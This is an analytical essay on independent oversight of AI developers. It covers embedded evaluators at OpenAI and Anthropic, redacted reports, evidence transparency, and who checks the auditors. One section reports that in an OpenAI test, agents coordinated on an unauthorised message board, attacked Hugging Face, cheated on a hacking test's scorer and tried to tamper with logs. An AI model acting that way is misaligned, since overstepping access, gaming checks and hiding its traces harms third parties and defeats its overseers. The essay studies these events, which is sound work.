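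Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers the lab's computing costs and must approve each team member. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report its requests and any refusals. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models.

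That last restriction is important because one purpose of embedding evaluators is to catch dangers that arise before release. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives the people testing it, the public version of its report will not include this finding. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version, and Transluce can also take complaints to it. How much this protects people depends on how the committee responds.

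Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to a developer has an unusual reason to impress that developer.

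Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because they were voluntary, and thinks OpenAI chose good partners. But he writes that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access, and that OpenAI presented them as keeping its commitments under the Accord without mentioning that pledge. Transluce also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

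OpenAI's assessors may also have to wait before they publish. A delay makes sense when a report describes a security hole that attackers could use, and researchers who find flaws in software commonly give the maker time to fix them. It makes less sense when evaluators find that a company broke a promise, since attackers can't exploit that information. A delay can also make a finding much less useful. If an evaluator discovers a fault in a model a week before release and publishes two months later, customers will have made their decisions without knowing about the fault.

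### What employees can tell an evaluator

Embedded evaluators can talk to the people who build the models. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks during training. Apollo could report this only if it found the gap in the system's logs or OpenAI confirmed the story. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because the engineer may be mistaken or Apollo may have misunderstood. But if Apollo had no access to the logs and OpenAI would not confirm the story, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. They might guess that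 the matter was serious, but they could not tell whether monitoring had failed or someone had confused the details. Apollo calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

The engineer also has to be willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. If it did so because they had raised concerns, their former colleagues would have good reason to keep awkward facts from evaluators. Dismissals on unrelated grounds, such as a breach of confidentiality, would not be evidence of retaliation, but they could still make employees more careful, because people who are unsure what they can disclose may disclose less than they are allowed to.

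OpenAI's formal policy expressly prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns and affirms their right to report to government agencies. Since April 2024, employees have also been able to use an anonymous line at any hour. The policy is worth having, but it relies on the company to recognise its own retaliation. It also covers employees, whereas outside evaluators have to fear losing their access to OpenAI rather than a job there.

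### The Forum's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, before either company had announced its terms. It sets out what evaluators and their supporters thought the companies should agree to, so it is a useful standard for judging the actual terms.

| The Forum's condition | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control their own reports | No payment and no veto, but friendships and indirect links through donors | Mixed: Transluce takes no payment, while Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
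| Several evaluators bring different views | Others take part, with less access | Four organisations, each with its own subject |
| Evaluators are open about methods, findings and terms | Mostly, subject to redactions | Partly: redactions, possible delays, and for Transluce no results on internal-only models |
| Developers cannot retaliate | Donors pay METR, but Anthropic controls its access | OpenAI controls access, though Transluce can complain to a board committee |
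| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Close | No |

Anthropic does better on access, and OpenAI does better on the number of organisations with a substantial role. Neither fully meets the condition on openness. The letter would allow redactions only temporarily and only to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security, but the rights that METR and Transluce describe cover non-public information in general.

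The Forum's condition on independence allows evaluators to charge a developer a fee but not to have other significant business with it. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, announced a large commercial partnership with the company in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 of its own staff to use Claude. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it. Accenture earns about $70 billion a year and would easily survive without Anthropic, so it could pass a test of dependence, but it is much harder to see how it meets the Forum's condition.

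To guard against retaliation, the letter calls for protection from lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. It doesn't spell out a right to continued access, which is the more serious gap for METR. A developer could fix this by agreeing to a fixed term of access that it could end early only for a stated reason, such as a leak. Evaluators could then publish a harsh report partway through the term without losing access for the rest of it.

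The Forum also has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The letter says that METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to adopt it, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. A common format should help readers compare evaluations. But AEF-1 comes from an association of evaluators, and developers can ignore it. The letter calls for someone to codify and enforce conditions like these.

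Evaluators wrote the letter, and they would benefit if companies followed it. Its signatories include the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. They also include people with no obvious stake in the evaluation business, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Most of the letter's demands would make evaluators harder to influence, so a reader who suspects their motives can still use it to judge the companies' terms.

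### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei's essay cited bank supervisors as a precedent, and Anthropic later likened METR's staff to examiners who work inside a bank. Gyges considers the comparison so misleading that it amounts to sabotaging real oversight.

Gyges is right that a bank cannot send its examiners home because it dislikes their questions, and this is the most important difference between them and METR. American supervisors can fine a bank, order it to change its practices and ban individuals from the industry. They can also refer crimes to prosecutors, but they don't send anyone to prison themselves, contrary to what Gyges suggests. METR can only publish its findings, and only while Anthropic gives it enough access to have any. Gyges adds that METR, with about 35 people, cannot keep track of a company with thousands.

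METR has never claimed such powers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post from some time before Amodei's essay, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Gyges accuses METR of complicity for failing to correct Amodei. The older post partly answers that accusation, though few people who read the essay in September are likely to have seen it.

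In other respects, METR fares better in the comparison. It publishes its conclusions, whereas bank examiners keep their scores confidential, even from depositors. Bank supervision is not financially independent either, since the federal agency that oversees national banks is funded by fees that those banks must pay. This is less of a problem than it was in Gujarat because a bank cannot withhold the fee from a strict examiner, although it can sometimes switch to another regulator. A compulsory levy on AI developers could fund evaluators in the same way, which would ease some of the worry about donors.

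Legal authority would not guarantee independence. The United States already has a government body that assesses AI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the centre as tiny and without a permanent leader, and says it has stopped publishing its research. State bank supervisors were lenient because they worried about local jobs, and a White House that wants American AI companies to succeed could put similar pressure on CAISSI. CAISSI's staff do not need a developer's donors or friendship, but METR currently gives readers more information about whether a model is safe.

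## Should the public rely on an evaluator's judgement or on published evidence?

METR publishes its conclusions, but it can't always publish the evidence for them. On 5 November 2026 it released its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers had to decide how much to trust METR's judgement.

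### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. The staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. They saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says they neither requested nor received access to try those models themselves. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned down some requests for data.

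Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covered only tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate was 1.3 or 3 times the old one. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

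The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Analyzing the data in other ways gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

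METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included intermediate measures of training, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These redactions affected some conclusions much more than others:

| Conclusion | What the public can examine |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast | METR's estimate, its margin of error and the alternative analyses |
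| Models were improving about twice as fast | The benchmark result, but not most of the other supporting evidence |
| AI caused most of the speed-up | Some staff interviews and polls, but not METR's main reasons |
| No clear bottleneck would prevent further acceleration | The conclusion, but not the analysis of bottlenecks |

METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Many people will have seen only a news summary. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

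### Reasoning from a redacted report

Outside experts can still learn a lot from what METR published. A day after its release, Cotra (2026) used it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report.

Her argument starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both training compute and how efficiently training uses it. If compute is growing no faster than before, efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Suppose compute and efficiency each used to contribute half a unit of progress a year. For progress to double to two units while compute still contributes half a unit, efficiency must contribute one and a half, three times as much as before.

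Making training more efficient takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour if compute for experiments stays the same. Tripling the rate of efficiency gains would then take nine times the labour. She first gives a range of four to nine times, because the inputs are uncertain. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

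Anyone can follow these steps and change the assumptions, but the result depends heavily on how much of the speed-up AI caused. In the simple version with equal contributions, the labour multiplier is about 7 if AI caused 80% of the speed-up, but only about 2.6 if it caused 30%. Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for favouring a high share. Readers who accept her arithmetic must therefore still take one of its most important inputs on trust. Cotra has more reason than most to trust that input, because she works with the people who wrote the report.

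Cotra also notes that her figure of ten is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls in October. Staff voted in those polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. In May, METR had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Readers can judge how much weight to give the match because they know how the October polls worked, but they cannot assess the redacted evidence in the same way.

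### Public and private versions of a risk report

Alongside the assessment, METR published a review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research. METR had read a private version of the report, so it could compare that with the public one.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic stated in the public version of its report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

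The public wording accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not tell whether "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.3 or 1.97. The difference mattered because, as Cotra describes Anthropic's safety policy, the company reaches its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when progress doubles and AI is plausibly the reason.

An evaluator who reads both the public and private versions can catch and correct wording like this without publishing the whole private text, which is a good argument for giving evaluators access even when the public can't have it. But the correction came almost three months after the risk report, and readers could not have made it themselves.

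### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

In September Cotra had argued that evaluators should aim for evidence transparency, which means publishing as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying about what they saw, but they could use the evidence to form their own views on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluators' judgement.

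Because most companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, she would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, proposing hypotheses about the risks and looking for ways to test them. Publishing their findings would help companies learn from one another. Social and legal barriers make it hard for competitors to share detailed information privately, so they learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents.

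Publication would also bring in scientists who don't work for the companies. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have less to gain than the companies' employees from developing AI quickly, so Cotra expects them to favour a different balance between safety and speed.

She also argues that published evidence lets people evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator examines a company and reports only a verdict, outsiders can hardly tell whether it investigated well. A company that wanted an easy examination could choose a friendly evaluator and publicise the result. This would be harder if other scientists expected to see the evidence and methods.

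The earlier model gives a rough estimate of how much such scrutiny helps. With a one-in-five chance of capture, a favourable report multiplied the odds of safety by 3.3. Suppose outside experts who saw the evidence would discredit half of the favourable reports on dangerous systems and none of those on safe ones. A favourable report that survived would multiply the odds by 6.6, so a reader who started out 80% sure that a system was safe would end up 96% sure instead of 93%. This benefit depends on competent people reading the evidence and on the public hearing about their criticisms.

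Cotra has a professional interest in the subject, but her proposal would make both METR and its rivals easier to criticise. METR's November assessment fell well short of that proposal because Anthropic had the final say on redactions.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Cotra's example of a fuller report is one she worked on. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. She and Hjalmar Wijk of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of their report. METR published their findings on 26 August.

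The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly. People had previously thought only one or two agents were involved, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the report that within four hours the agents had found a universal way to cheat on the hacking test, ExploitGym. They then worked together for days to trick the software that scored it, and tried to tamper with logs.

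Apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions. The investigators published an appendix on their methods, but not their prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Readers could also compare the report with OpenAI's own account, published the same day, although Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still left some things undisclosed.

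Even this report requires some trust in the investigators' judgement. Three people would each have to read about 500 messages an hour to cover all 70,000 in six eight-hour days, so readers depend on how the team selected and summarised the material. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that 7% of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed. A reader who had the transcripts but did not know this could have reached the wrong conclusion about what the agents did.

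The incident was also easier to write about openly than Anthropic's research. An account of how agents cheated on a test can leave out how OpenAI trains its models. But to show why Anthropic's models are improving faster, METR would have to describe the improvements, which are what Anthropic most wants to keep from its competitors.

### Reasons to keep evidence private

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. For example, a full description of the gaps in a company's monitoring could help an attacker before the company closed them. Anthropic instead wants evaluators to study the unpublished information and share evidence and "reasoned conclusions".

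Anthropic said its November redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." People who worry that AI is advancing too quickly have reason to take this seriously, because they would not want METR to publish instructions for speeding it up. But keeping rivals behind also makes Anthropic money, and readers can't tell which motive was behind a borderline redaction. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

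Published evidence can help the public even if, as others argue, most readers could not use it themselves. The hospital buyer would learn little from a spreadsheet of training measurements, but she could benefit if a university statistician found a mistake in it. Evidence transparency needs only enough capable readers outside the company and the evaluator, and some way for everyone else to hear what they find.

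C. Thi Nguyen, the philosopher who wrote about cognitive islands, raises a deeper objection in *Transparency Is Surveillance*. Experts often have reasons that only other experts can understand. If they have to justify themselves to the public, they may make up reasons that sound better to outsiders, a danger the philosopher Onora O'Neill described earlier. Nguyen also worries that experts who take the demand seriously may limit themselves to decisions they can explain to non-experts, and so stop using much of what they know.

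Suppose an evaluator who has read thousands of transcripts senses that a model's explanations are evasive, but can't yet say exactly why. If she could publish only what she could demonstrate to a general reader, she might report the number of rules the model broke and leave out her suspicion. Her report would be easier to check but would omit something readers should know.

Nguyen thinks transparency has a drawback that people tend to overlook, but he doesn't conclude that experts should work in secret, since transparency also exposes corruption and bias. The drawback is smaller under Cotra's proposal, because evaluators would explain themselves mainly to other scientists. Even so, a scientist from another field might dismiss a sound judgement about a model's hidden aims.

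Evaluators can reduce the drawback further by publishing their judgements alongside the evidence and labelling them as judgements. METR did this when it called its 80% figure a subjective estimate and disclosed that its team was not unanimous about the overall speed-up. Readers can use the estimate without mistaking it for a measurement.

### Describing what the developer removed

When a developer insists on redactions, the evaluator can at least describe what is missing and how much it matters. METR's staff did this for their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), reading both the redacted and unredacted versions and commenting on the differences. In a March 2026 review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) listed the public evidence it had used separately from the non-public evidence Anthropic had shared.

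Readers still have to trust that the description is complete and that the evaluator correctly judged which redactions were important. Some redacted material is hard to describe without revealing it, as METR found in November. An evaluator may also hesitate to criticise redactions. METR noted that its willingness to do so could affect its future access to companies.

A list of redactions can also miss evidence that a developer left out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in Anthropic's report. But that report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

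Published evidence also leaves out anything that nobody collected. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving its models and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this but couldn't report what the check would have found.

Evaluators could improve their reports by publishing two estimates, one based on all the evidence and one based only on the public evidence. If both of METR's estimates of the speed-up had been about two, readers would know that the private evidence made little difference. If the public evidence alone had supported any figure from 20% to 90% for AI's share, they would know that the figure of 80% depended mostly on the private evidence. Publishing both estimates would reveal little about how Anthropic trains its models.

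### Showing everything to someone else

A developer could also show the full evidence to a second evaluator or a public body. PulseAugur's summary of a 2025 METR note lists government bodies, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries as possible recipients of information too sensitive to publish. METR also acknowledged that requiring disclosure might lead developers to avoid looking for dangers they would then have to report.

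A second opinion is most useful where the first evaluator had to rely on judgement. Much of what METR saw at Anthropic was ambiguous, and another team might have interpreted it differently. A second opinion could also ease doubts about the first team's independence. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, but readers worried about such ties might prefer a reviewer from another organisation. The public would still be relying on experts' judgement, and the second opinion would add little if both evaluators depended on the same company's goodwill.

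Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report at all. A legislature can demand documents that an evaluator can only request, but the public would have to trust the legislature to have good technical advice and not to release only the parts that suited its members.

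Sharing the evidence with more people or organisations also gives thieves more targets. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. A government office or a small research group would need good security before a developer could reasonably give it details of how to train a leading model.

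### Publishing the evidence later

Some evidence is sensitive only for a while. A training method, for instance, loses much of its commercial value once competitors find something better. An evaluator could agree with the developer on a date for releasing the redacted material, perhaps a year later.

A fixed release date would give the evaluator a reason to be careful, since experts would eventually compare its judgement with the evidence. To guard against changes to the files before then, the evaluator could deposit a copy with a third party and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if the files changed. Readers would have to trust the developer not to find a reason to postpone the release.

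The public would also have to act before seeing the evidence. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as they used to, a six-month delay covers as much progress as a year did before. Evidence published later would help people judge METR's record, but it might arrive too late to inform decisions about the models METR had studied.

### Tests that others can repeat

Readers have the least need to trust an evaluator when they can repeat its tests. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. Two weeks after its assessment of Anthropic, METR published a study of public models by Kinniment and colleagues. They described their methods and robustness checks, and explained in appendices how they estimated task difficulty. Other researchers can use the same models to look for mistakes or try different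 assumptions.

Repeating a test shows whether the result holds up, but not whether the test measures the right thing. Outsiders may also be unable to repeat it exactly, because evaluators often keep some questions secret so that developers can't train models on them.

The more serious limit is that outsiders can test only the models they can use. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of Anthropic's internal models made that explanation much less plausible. Repeating tests on public models, however carefully, could not have settled the question.

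AI medical scribes are much easier to test openly. Supply Ontario's test recordings were simulated, so the agency could publish them without revealing any patient's information. It could also publish each vendor's notes and the evaluators' marks, and make new recordings for the next round so vendors could not prepare for them. Clinics would have to trust that the published notes were the ones the software had produced. But their doctors could listen to the recordings, decide whether real consultations sound like that, and see which scribes had named the wrong drug.

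## Who checks the evaluators, and where does the checking stop?

Doctors who can play the test recordings themselves have little need to trust the evaluator. But outsiders can't repeat most of what an embedded evaluator does inside an AI company, so they may want somebody to check the evaluator's work. If a hospital trusts an AI scribe because an evaluator vouched for it, and trusts the evaluator because an inspector checked its work, the hospital still needs a reason to trust the inspector. Philosophers call a series like this a regress.

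In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC lectures, O'Neill (2002) doubts that anyone can complete the series of checks. She asks whether the people whose job is to keep others honest, such as auditors, examiners and the police, are themselves trustworthy. She argues that every guarantee is incomplete, so even elaborate safeguards "must, in the end, be backed by" trust. On this argument, an audit moves the public's trust from the company to the auditor but does not remove the need for it.

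O'Neill still wants checks, but not ones that distort the work they are meant to protect. League tables that counted passes gave schools a reason to choose easier exam boards, and hospitals could shorten their waiting lists by favouring quick procedures over urgent ones. Judging AI evaluators by how many tests they ran would probably lead them to run a lot of quick tests. O'Neill prefers what she calls intelligent accountability, in which people explain their successes and failures to independent judges with enough time and experience to assess them.

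The sociologist Susan Shapiro had reached a similar conclusion from studying stockbrokers, insurers and others who act for strangers. *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987) points out that the guardians who watch these people also act for strangers. The guardians know more than the people they protect, need some discretion and mostly work out of sight, so Shapiro concludes that they too have to be trusted.

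She adds that guardians give dishonest people something new to exploit. Some swindlers try to get inspected, hoping for an incompetent or corrupt inspector, because a pass helps them sell. Others have told investors that an insurance company would cover any losses, when the insurer was a shell the swindlers ran.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made the harsher charge in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can reassure people without informing them much. Auditors often examine an organisation's procedures for controlling its work, because these are easier to audit than the work itself. An evaluator of AI scribes could do the same by confirming that the vendor has a written testing policy without ever listening to a consultation. *In checking, we trust*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, repeats Power's example of four people loading trucks who are so worried that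 one of them will slack that they hire a fifth to watch, but the fifth can slack too.

### Is the regress hopeless?

Ancient sceptics noticed that a chain of reasons must go on forever, loop back on itself or stop at something unsupported. The same is true of a chain of inspectors. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants certainty, but the hospital buyer only needs to be confident enough to sign or refuse a contract.

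The probability model of capture suggests that doubts about higher layers matter less and less. With a one-in-five chance that the evaluator is captured, its favourable report multiplied the odds of safety by 3.3. Now add an inspector that exposes half of all captured evaluators and never accuses an honest one:

| Who checks the evaluator | Factor for a favourable report |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.3 |
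| An inspector with a one-in-five chance of being captured | 4.2 |
| The same inspector, watched by a second one with the same skill and the same chance of capture | 4.3 |
| An inspector who is certainly honest | 4.6 |

The first inspector helps a good deal even though it might be captured. The second adds little, and a third would add about 0.01. So trust in the evaluators doesn't have to depend on an endless series of inspectors, and a society can reasonably stop after a layer or two.

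This depends on the layers failing separately. If whatever captures the evaluator always captures the inspector too, the inspector never exposes anyone and the factor stays at 3.3. Shapiro writes that overlapping guardians sometimes back one another up, but that where they depend on one another, one failure can set off others.

Evaluators can also review each other, as large American accounting firms once did. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen's work in 2001 and gave it a clean report, around the time that Andersen's client Enron collapsed. Each firm in such an arrangement knows that another will soon review it, which gives it a reason to be lenient, and two captured evaluators could vouch for each other indefinitely.

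Evaluators who check one another deserve more trust when their findings can be compared with facts that none of them controls. The engineers who repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat might have colluded with the auditors, but anyone with the right equipment could have measured the same chimney. For an AI scribe, the checking can end with a doctor who remembers which drug she prescribed. Nobody has found a similar stopping point for checking whether a model has hidden aims, so more layers of inspectors can establish that an evaluator was honest and careful, but not that its conclusion was right.

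### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron, the United States stopped relying on accounting firms to review each other. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the board, and Congress oversees the SEC.

The effect of the inspections is hard to measure among American auditors alone, because all of them became subject to inspection. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The board is supposed to inspect these auditors too, but some governments did not allow it in. Auditors whom the board could inspect more often warned that a company might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in internal controls. Their clients also seemed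 to manipulate earnings less.

Countries that kept the inspectors out may differ from the others in many ways. But Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups of auditors before inspections began, and the gap appeared both in countries with their own regulator and in countries without one. Both findings make it more likely that American inspections caused the gap.

More warnings are an improvement only if companies deserve them, and nervous auditors might issue one whenever they were in doubt. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, by Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, found that auditors whose work inspectors had criticised then gave more adverse opinions on clients' internal controls, and that these went to clients that warranted them. Audits also became more expensive.

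In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Brandon Gipper and two colleagues found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once public oversight of auditors began, which suggests that investors found the figures more credible. This is better evidence about trust than a survey, because the investors were risking money.

Inspectors can fail as well. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, partly over its use of stolen information about which of its audits the board that inspects auditors planned to review. Some of that information came from people KPMG had hired from the board. An inspection reveals less about an auditor's ordinary work if the auditor knows about it in advance, just as a test reveals less about a model that recognises it as a test.

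AI evaluators have no equivalent of the PCAOB. An inspector could read the evidence that METR had to leave out of its assessment of Anthropic, check that the transcripts an evaluator cites exist, and ask the evaluator's staff whether anyone had pressed them to soften a finding. None of this requires settling a scientific dispute. The inspector would need legal access to the developer's confidential information, which an association of evaluators cannot give it. It would also need people who understand the tests, and there are so few that it might have to hire from the evaluators it inspects.

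### Rivals and outsiders

A rival who wants to find a mistake may look harder than an official inspector. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and gives several examples of outsiders finding what official examiners had missed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested face-recognition software for years without measuring how its accuracy varied between groups of people. *Gender Shades*, an outside audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, then found that commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph made errors on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In 2019, NIST measured such differences and found that some software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white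 men.

NIST may have been honest throughout, but it had not asked the question, so an inspector who checked its work against its own test plan would have found nothing wrong. Outsiders helped because they cared about different people. Raji and colleagues think a company's internal auditors tend to have a similar blind spot. The makers of policing software, for instance, listen more to the police who use it than to the residents the police watch.

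Outsiders could test those face-recognition products because the companies sold access to them. They cannot test an unreleased model or inspect a company's training records. In every established audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed, auditors had some way to get confidential information, which outside auditors of AI often lacked.

Companies may also exploit outsiders' findings. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition system from photographs it collected online, advertised it as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method developed by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Even if the claim was true, it did not address the legal complaints about how the company got the photographs. Raji and colleagues conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable. Their effect depends on who chooses the auditor and the scope, what access and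 protection the auditor has, what standards apply and what must happen afterwards.

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a paper on misinformation, makes a more general case for rivalry. It compares having one authority, such as an AI system, filter out false claims with letting many human intermediaries contest each other's claims. It argues for the second approach because a single authority's mistakes may go unchallenged. The argument applies best to questions about AI that rivals can settle by checking the facts. On other questions, the public may see only that experts disagree.

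Who the rivals are also matters. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing AI in the European Union, describes audits by researchers and civil society as vital alongside those that companies commission. But *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. An accounting firm and a start-up that compete for the same clients gain little by publicly accusing each other of being too lenient.

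### Whistleblowers and lawsuits

Insiders sometimes know what every outside checker has missed. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and identified who had exposed each one. Employees accounted for about 17%, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. If the public had relied on auditors alone, it would have learned about far fewer of these cases. The figures don't show what share of all fraud each group would catch, because they cover only frauds that were exposed.

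An engineer may know that her company steered an evaluator away from a faulty monitoring system, or a junior evaluator may know that her boss dropped a finding to keep a client. By speaking up, either can keep later checkers from passing the error along, but she takes a serious risk. Raji and colleagues cite the dismissal of Google researchers who criticised large language models, and reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

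California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects some of these people. A developer may not retaliate against employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and large developers must offer an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. But the protection is for the developer's own employees, so it does not seem to cover METR's staff at Anthropic.

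The threat of a lawsuit gives evaluators a different reason not to skip tests, because they could have to pay for the harm a negligent report causes. A court can also force them to hand over their records. But the people who rely on a report may have no right to sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender could not recover damages for mere carelessness from accountants who had checked a borrower's books, because the accountants had been working for the borrower. Other American courts have since made it easier for such readers to recover damages, but a hospital that relied on a report commissioned by the vendor could face the same obstacle as the lender.

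Liability also has side effects. According to Shapiro, it encourages people to protect themselves, as when doctors order unnecessary tests or managers avoid hearing bad news. An AI evaluator that feared lawsuits might fill its reports with so many warnings that readers could not tell which mattered. It might also fear the developer's lawyers more than the public's, and leave out criticism it could not prove in court. Raji and colleagues list legal immunity among the protections some audit systems give auditors.

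Insurance could help, but Shapiro reports disagreement about this too. Some people think insurance makes the insured careless. Others point out that insurers inspect their customers' operations and demand better controls, because they have to pay if something goes wrong. An insurer of AI evaluators would at least have a financial reason to find out which of them did poor work, although it would have few past claims to learn from.

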